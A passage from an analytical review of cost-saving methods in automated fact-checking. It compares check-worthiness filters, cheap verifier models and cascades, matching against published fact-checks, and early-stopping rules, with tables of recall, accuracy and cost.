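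In the first presidential debate of 2024, LiveFC gave verdicts on 352 claims by Donald Trump, disputing 205, and 339 by Joe Biden, disputing 170. The debate lasted about 90 minutes, so LiveFC gave a verdict roughly every eight seconds. V and Setty write that some of the claims it detected were false positives or too insignificant, and that they removed these afterwards. They don't say how many they removed or whether the 691 verdicts include them. They also don't give the number of sentences in the debate, so the share that passed the filter is unknown.

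LiveFC found all 30 claims that PolitiFact checked, while ClaimBuster, with a threshold of 0.5, found about 15% of the claims NPR selected in 2016. But a filter that passes most of a debate will include most of what journalists choose, and even with no misses among 30 claims, the true miss rate could be almost 10%. LiveFC's verdicts on those 30 claims had a macro-F1 of 0.84 when compared with PolitiFact's. Because the filter missed none of the claims, all the errors came from the verifier.

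LiveFC also loses part of the saving, because a language model rewrites every sentence so that it makes sense on its own before the filter scores it. Forcha and colleagues avoided this kind of rewriting in CLAIMGATE because it can change a claim before the system checks it.

Neither the Duke team nor V and Setty compared their pipeline with and without its filter. Forcha and colleagues made that comparison only for the 50 lines without claims. None of the three teams measured how many false claims a complete pipeline catches in real speech with the filter on and off.

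Such a comparison would need only one run of the verifier. The researchers could verify every sentence, save the verdicts, and then see which sentences the filter would have removed. At GPT-6 Astra's price, judging an average 2016 primary debate would cost about $13, not including the cost of searching for evidence. People would still have to label the sentences and check the verdicts, which would be most of the work.

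### Filtering AI-written text

Developers also use automated fact-checkers to measure how accurate a language model's answers are. These programs typically split an answer into short claims, look for evidence on each, and calculate factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Many first drop opinions, advice and other unverifiable statements.

How much a filter can save depends on how many claims in the answers are check-worthy. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) labelled 94 ChatGPT answers, chosen because they were full of facts and likely to contain errors. Of the 311 sentences, 277 (89%) were check-worthy, as were 661 of the 678 individual claims (97.5%). A perfect filter would have avoided only 17 verification calls on those claims.

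Wang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, to pick out the sentences with factual claims. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 89% for passing every sentence. It wrongly removed 46 check-worthy sentences, which, together with its accuracy, implies that it removed 68 in all. About two-thirds of the sentences it removed needed checking. By the cost formula, this filter is worth using only if missing a check-worthy sentence costs less than 1.5 verification calls. The limit for ClaimBuster on debates is about ten.

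The best verifier in the same study recognised 80% of false claims. If it ran after this filter, which passed 83% of the check-worthy sentences, it would catch about 67%. This estimate depends on the same assumptions as the one for CLAIMGATE.

A filter can remove more from ordinary chatbot conversations. In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) used two methods to extract claims from the answers in 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations, excluding mathematics and coding. People judged 100 claims from each method and found 40% of one method's claims check-worthy and 64% of the other's, so a perfect filter would avoid 60% or 36% of verification calls.

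One extraction method produced 31,108 claims to filter from these conversations, and the other produced 90,797. The share of conversations with at least one check-worthy claim ranged from 18% to 76%, depending on the extraction method and the filter.

#### How much different checkers drop

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared several methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three people labelled the sentences, and 63% of those in the final sample contained a factual claim. A perfect filter would therefore drop 37%. The two percentage columns below follow from that base rate and each method's precision and recall:

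| Method | Sentences dropped | Factual sentences missed | Claims extracted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFE, without its relevance check | 3% | 0.5% | 22,786 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 23% | 4% | Not applicable |
| AFaCTA | 25% | 5.5% | Not applicable |
| Claimify | 37% | 6% | 12,406 |
| VeriScore | 57% | 32% | 7,420 |

Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify drops about the right number of sentences. It first removes sentences with nothing verifiable and cuts the unverifiable parts out of the rest. It then removes any sentence whose meaning is still unclear from the context, such as "They will update the policy next year" when nothing shows who "they" are. It therefore misses some claims deliberately, because checking the wrong interpretation could produce a misleading verdict. The comparison may favour Claimify, since one of its developers helped label the sentences.

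VeriScore makes the fewest verification calls but misses almost a third of the factual sentences. Even in sentences that pass, it can leave out details, and overall it captured only 56% of the verifiable information. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had reported that 93% of the time, human raters looking for the most verifiable and least unverifiable content preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's. VeriScore does very well on the second criterion, since 98% of the sentences it passed contained a factual claim.

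SAFE extracts so many claims partly because it splits sentences finely. It split one sentence about Longwood House into separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Merging overlapping claims like these would save calls without losing information.

SAFE normally also uses a language model to remove claims that aren't relevant to the question. Song and colleagues tested this relevance check on five texts and found that it removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. Running the check and an earlier rewriting step with GPT-4 cost at least $1.70 per 100 claims. The check removed about 11 of every 100 claims, so this comes to about 15 cents for each verification call avoided, although part of that cost is for the rewriting step.

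A later system, *VeriFastScore* (2025), may gain even less from dropping claims before verification. It extracts and verifies claims in the same model run, so there are no separate verification calls for a filter to save.

#### How dropping claims changes the score

Suppose an answer contains eight true claims, two false ones and five opinions. If the checker counts the opinions as unsupported claims, factual precision is 8 ÷ 15, or 53%. If a filter drops the opinions first, precision is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, which is a better measure of the answer's accuracy. But if the filter also drops one of the false claims, precision rises to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%, and the model looks more accurate than it is.

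Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to stop unverifiable statements from lowering a text's factuality score. The effect of such a filter varies greatly with the type of text. VeriScore extracted an average of 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when it wrote stories. A checker that kept every statement would give the stories a very low score.

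Removing irrelevant claims can lower a model's factual precision. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, added a relevance filter to VeriScore and tested models trained in different ways. For models that gave long answers, factual precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. The models had been getting credit for true statements that didn't answer the question. For example, one model that didn't recognise the garden designer Diego Suarez gave general facts about garden designers.

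The real decrease is probably smaller because the relevance filter removed many relevant claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand and compared their labels with the filter's. The filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Together with Song and colleagues' test of SAFE, this suggests that about half the claims such filters remove are relevant.

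The score can become almost meaningless when a checker finds nothing to verify. One of the models usually answered in a word or two, and VeriScore extracted an average of 0.1 claims per answer to the general questions. The model's precision was 0.101 when answers without claims were counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing the score with the number of claims and the share of questions a model declines to answer.

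## Other ways to spend less on verification

A filter saves money by leaving some sentences unchecked, including any check-worthy claims it fails to flag. Other methods check every claim but spend less on each. They introduce their own errors, mostly wrong verdicts, but readers can at least see and dispute those.

### Cheaper verifiers and cascades

Judging whether a document supports a claim has become very cheap. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, from October 2026, compares GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial "decision model". Jev picks one answer from a fixed set and gives a probability, but writes no text. Both models judged the same 495 claims against documents the researchers supplied. Human labellers had found 297 claims supported and 198 unsupported.

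| Verifier | Cost per 1,000 claims | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | $0.048 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |
| Jev, with Astra for unsure cases | $2.92 | 74.1% | 19.2% |

The sample is too small to tell the three accuracy figures apart. But Jev approved 46 unsupported claims and Astra 28 (last column), a gap too large to be chance. Jev also confirmed more of the supported claims (82%, compared with 73%), which is why the two look equal on accuracy. Since wrong approvals do the most harm, a fact-checker would usually prefer Astra.

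*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 2,992 claims, two cheap decision models caught about 67% of unsupported claims, while a frontier model caught 79.5%.

The third row of the table shows a cascade. Jev judges every claim, and its verdict is final if the probability it gives is close enough to 0 or 1. Astra judges the rest, about 30% of the claims, so the cascade costs a third as much as using Astra for everything.

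Some cascades accept only one kind of verdict from the cheap model. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small model's verdict stands only if it is "supported" with a confidence above 0.99. Hobbs and Hinson's system similarly skips its frontier model when both cheap models confidently find a claim supported. This rule settled 20% of 29,320 claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The remaining mistakes in such a design are approvals of unsupported claims.

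An operator who most wants to avoid approving unsupported claims can instead let the cheap model's rejections stand and send its approvals to the expensive one. Based on the counts for Jev and Astra, the pair would approve 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, fewer than Astra alone, for about $5.26 per 1,000 claims. But it would confirm only 206 of the 297 supported claims, compared with Astra's 218.

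Both researchers behind the Jev comparison work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification, though they have published their predictions and code. Their prices exclude the cost of searching for evidence. Putta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o with web search costs about $30 per 1,000 claims, including the search engine's charges. If searching cost $20 per 1,000 claims, switching from Astra to Jev would cut the total from about $29 to $20, a saving of less than a third.

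### Comparing a filter with random skipping

A cascade can improve accuracy because some claims go to a better model, however they are selected. To test whether selecting by confidence helped, the researchers also sent claims to Astra at random. Sending 31% at random cost $2.81 and gave an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 74.0% when the same share was selected by Jev's confidence. Selecting by confidence did better at all six shares they tried, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, but 495 claims are too few to rule out luck. The saving depends on how many claims skip Astra, and the results don't establish that it matters which ones do. Jev's probability separates supported from unsupported claims well, but it is much worse at identifying Jev's wrong verdicts, which is what a cascade relies on it to do.

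A filter needs the same control. If a program passes 22% of sentences at random, it will find about 22% of the check-worthy ones, so a random filter's recall equals its pass rate. Three filters from earlier sections compare with that as follows:

| Filter | Pass rate | Recall | Gain over random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ClaimBuster on debates | 22% | 67% | 45 points |
| ChatGPT on ChatGPT's answers | 78% | 83% | 5 points |
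| OpinionFinder on debates | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

The second and third filters have the higher recall, but they choose sentences hardly better than a coin flip would.

Verifying every sentence in a sample once, as the previous section suggested, shows how many false claims the filter keeps. To find out whether the filter does better than chance, an operator can add a random control:

1. Go back to the full sample, remove as many sentences at random as the filter would stop, and count the false claims that remain.
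2. Repeat the random removal a few hundred times to see how much the count varies.

Suppose 1,000 sentences include 20 false claims, and the filter passes 220 sentences, including 13 of those claims. A random selection of 220 sentences would include 4.4 of them on average and rarely more than 8, so the filter is clearly better than chance. If it passed only 6, the operator couldn't tell whether it was better than chance.

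The cascade's threshold also has to be chosen on different claims from the ones used to test it. The results in the table, 74.1% accuracy at a cost of $2.92, come from a threshold chosen on separate claims. When the researchers chose the threshold on the test claims themselves, accuracy rose to 75.8% and the cost fell to $1.62.

### When to remove the filter

When verification gets cheaper, a filter saves less money but misses just as many claims. With ClaimBuster's debate figures, it avoids 782 calls per 1,000 sentences and misses 78 claims, whichever verifier comes next:

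| Verifier | Price per call | Saved per 1,000 sentences | Saved per missed claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fact-checker, one day per claim | $250 | $195,500 | $2,500 |
| GPT-4o with web search | $0.03 | $23 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra, evidence supplied | $0.009 | $7 | $0.09 |
| Jev, evidence supplied | $0.00005 | $0.04 | $0.0005 |

With Jev as the verifier, the filter could cost more than it saves, because scoring 1,000 sentences for check-worthiness with GPT-5.2 costs $0.25, about five times as much as having Jev judge them all.

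An operator can remove a filter gradually, by lowering the threshold as the price falls. In the council meeting audit, recovering a claim took about 7 calls among stopped sentences that scored 0.3 to 0.5, and 25 calls among those that scored 0.1 to 0.3. The labellers found no check-worthy sentences in their sample from below 0.1, so suppose the true rate there is one in 200. The cost of recovering one claim would then be:

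| Price per call | Scores 0.3 to 0.5 | Scores 0.1 to 0.3 | Scores below 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 cents | $0.70 | $2.50 | $20.00 |
| 3 cents | $0.21 | $0.75 | $6.00 |
| 0.4 cents | $0.03 | $0.10 | $0.80 |

If the editors would pay $1 to catch one more claim, the threshold should be 0.3 when a call costs 10 cents and 0.1 when it costs 3 cents. At 0.4 cents, even the lowest-scoring sentences are worth verifying, and the filter is unnecessary. That conclusion assumes that one in 200 of those sentences contains a claim worth catching, so the operator should label several hundred more of them before removing the filter.

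Without a filter, the verifier also judges greetings and small talk, and it may return verdicts on some of them, as Forcha and colleagues found. The operator can apply the check-worthiness score after verification instead, to decide which verdicts to publish. The operator can then still send an editor a low-scoring sentence that the evidence contradicts, which a filter before the verifier would have removed.

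None of this applies when people do the verifying, since a fact-checker's day isn't getting cheaper.

### A second look at stopped sentences

An operator can also have a stronger model recheck the claims the filter rejects. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) did this in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* while building a dataset of 61,514 fact-checked claims. They needed to remove claims that nobody could check from the text alone, such as fragments or captions that only make sense with a video. GPT-3.5 Turbo screened every claim but rejected many that were checkable. GPT-4, which cost more, then rechecked only the rejected claims and restored many of them.

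This order protects recall because the system loses a claim only if both models reject it. If the first model misses a share m₁ of check-worthy claims and the second misses a share m₂ of those, then

recall = 1 − m₁ × m₂.

ClaimBuster misses 33% of check-worthy debate sentences. A second model that recognised half of those would raise recall from 67% to about 83%. Rechecking the sentences that passed would instead save some verification calls but might lose more claims.

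Saju and colleagues don't report how much money the method saved or how many claims it recovered. Their totals show that GPT-4 reread at least 23% of the claims, because that share failed both checks. The share would be much larger in a debate, since ClaimBuster stops 78% of sentences, but GPT-5.2 could reread 782 stopped sentences for about 20 cents. The operator would also pay to verify the sentences the second model passes, including any it passes by mistake.

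The second model may catch a smaller share of the claims the first one missed than it catches overall, because models tend to fail on the same cases. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. A second model is most likely to help if it has something the first lacks, such as different training data or access to the sentences before the claim.

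### Fewer steps per claim

#### Reusing published fact-checks

*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tests a common way to match posts with published fact-checks. An embedding model retrieves the most similar fact-checks from a database, and a language model then decides whether each one is relevant to the post.

The second step is necessary because most of the fact-checks retrieved in the first are irrelevant. Annotators judged 16,000 pairs of posts and retrieved fact-checks in 20 languages and found only 16% relevant. The best model, Mistral Large with examples in the prompt, reached a macro-F1 of 82% when the post and fact-check were in the same language and 81% when they were in different languages. Most other models' scores fell more across languages. These models date from before late 2024, and newer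 ones may do better.

In a sample of the models' mistakes, about 65% came from matching claims that only shared a topic, such as two different claims about COVID-19 vaccines. A strict cut-off prevents many false matches but also rejects more correct ones. When the aim is to save money, a strict cut-off is safer, because a missed match only means verifying the claim as usual, while a false match gives the claim a verdict about something else. Even a correct match can supply an outdated verdict, since a claim that rents have risen 40% since 2021 may be false one year and true the next.

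How much work matching saves depends on how often speakers repeat claims that someone has already checked. In Duke's live test, 15% of the sentences that passed the filter had a match, and some of those matches were wrong. Matching also takes computation. Judging ten candidates one at a time takes ten runs of a language model, about as many as the nine in the ClaimCheck example, though each run is shorter.

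#### Stopping once the evidence is sufficient

The system in *Evergreen*, from April 2026, shows how much a verifier can save by not reading every review or conversation in a collection. How soon it can stop depends on the claim:

- "Some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad" is settled by the first review that praises it.
- "The reviews do not mention any vegan options" is refuted by the first review that mentions one.
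- "Most reviews are positive" is settled when the unread reviews can no longer change the answer, or when a random sample makes the answer nearly certain.

The researchers turned off one cost-saving feature at a time. Without early stopping, verification cost 9.5 times as much on average. That figure includes the effect of two features that depend on early stopping, reading the most relevant items first and estimating from a sample. Turning off the filter for unrelated items made almost no difference, because its threshold was set low to protect recall and let nearly everything through.

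With Claude Opus 4.6, all the features together cut the cost from $15.88 to $5.05 per claim with no loss of accuracy, but the test had only 32 claims. A verifier that reads a sample can miss the one review that disproves a claim. Reading every review can also cause errors. The system misjudged the true claim about vegan options only when it read every review, because the model misclassified one of them as a counterexample.

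When a verifier searches the web, the amount of remaining evidence is unknown, so it needs a different stopping rule. *Look It Up* (2025) recommends a limit of one search for stable, well-defined facts and reports diminishing returns from repeated searches. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work on search agents in which accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. According to *Stop or Clarify?* (2026), however, a small amount of extra evidence sometimes corrects a wrong verdict, so stopping too soon can leave errors uncorrected. A reasonable compromise is to stop after one search if the sources clearly agree and allow up to three if they don't.

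#### Calling the verifier less often

Some systems call a verifier after every search to ask whether the evidence is complete. Roh and Han (2026), in *CoVeR*, avoid most of these calls with a simple calculation. For each fact the system still needs, they compute

margin = 1 − similarity to the closest sentence found so far,

using embeddings. If the largest margin is above 0.16, at least one fact is clearly missing, so the system searches again without asking the verifier.

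One test question asks which of two films had the director who died earlier. After two searches, the system had not found who directed the second film. The largest margin was 0.18, so it skipped the verifier both times. The third search found the director, the margin fell to 0.13, and the verifier confirmed that the evidence was complete.

On two sets of questions, this removed 62% and 68% of verifier calls and changed the share of correct answers by at most 0.3 percentage points. On a third set it removed 93%, but the verifier almost never found the evidence complete on that set, so nearly any rule could have skipped its calls.

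Roh and Han also ran the random control, and here the signal helped. When they skipped the same number of calls at random instead of using the signal, the system stopped at the same point as the full version less often, by 6.4 and 7.0 percentage points on the first two sets. They tested question answering, where overall accuracy was low (8% to 31%), so the savings may differ in fact-checking.

A wrong skip does much less harm here than in a check-worthiness filter, because the system can't finish early without the verifier's approval. The only result is more searching, at most half a round per question on average.

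### Choosing between them

A filter is the better choice when most sentences contain nothing worth checking and each check takes human labour. If most sentences are check-worthy, as in many AI-written answers, or if a missed claim could do serious harm, it is better to check every sentence with a cheaper method.

The methods can be combined, but each one reduces what the others save. ClaimBuster's filter saves about $7 per 1,000 debate sentences with Astra as the verifier but only $2.28 with the cascade, and it misses the same 78 claims in both cases. An operator should make verification cheaper first, then work out whether the filter is still worth using.

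| Method | What it saves | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Check-worthiness filter (ClaimBuster, debates) | 78% of verification calls | Misses 33% of check-worthy claims |
| Cheaper verifier (Jev instead of Astra) | 99% of the cost of judging | Approves 23% of unsupported claims, up from 14% |
| Cascade (Jev, then Astra) | 67% of the cost of judging | Approves 19% of unsupported claims, up from 14% |
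| Second look at stopped sentences | Nothing compared with the filter alone, but it recovers missed claims | More wrong passes |
| Matching with published fact-checks | Search and verdict for repeated claims, 15% in Duke's test | Verdicts that belong to another claim or are out of date |
| Early stopping (*Evergreen*) | About nine-tenths of the cost | Can miss evidence it never reads |
| Skipping verifier calls (Roh and Han) | 62–68% of calls | Some unnecessary searches |
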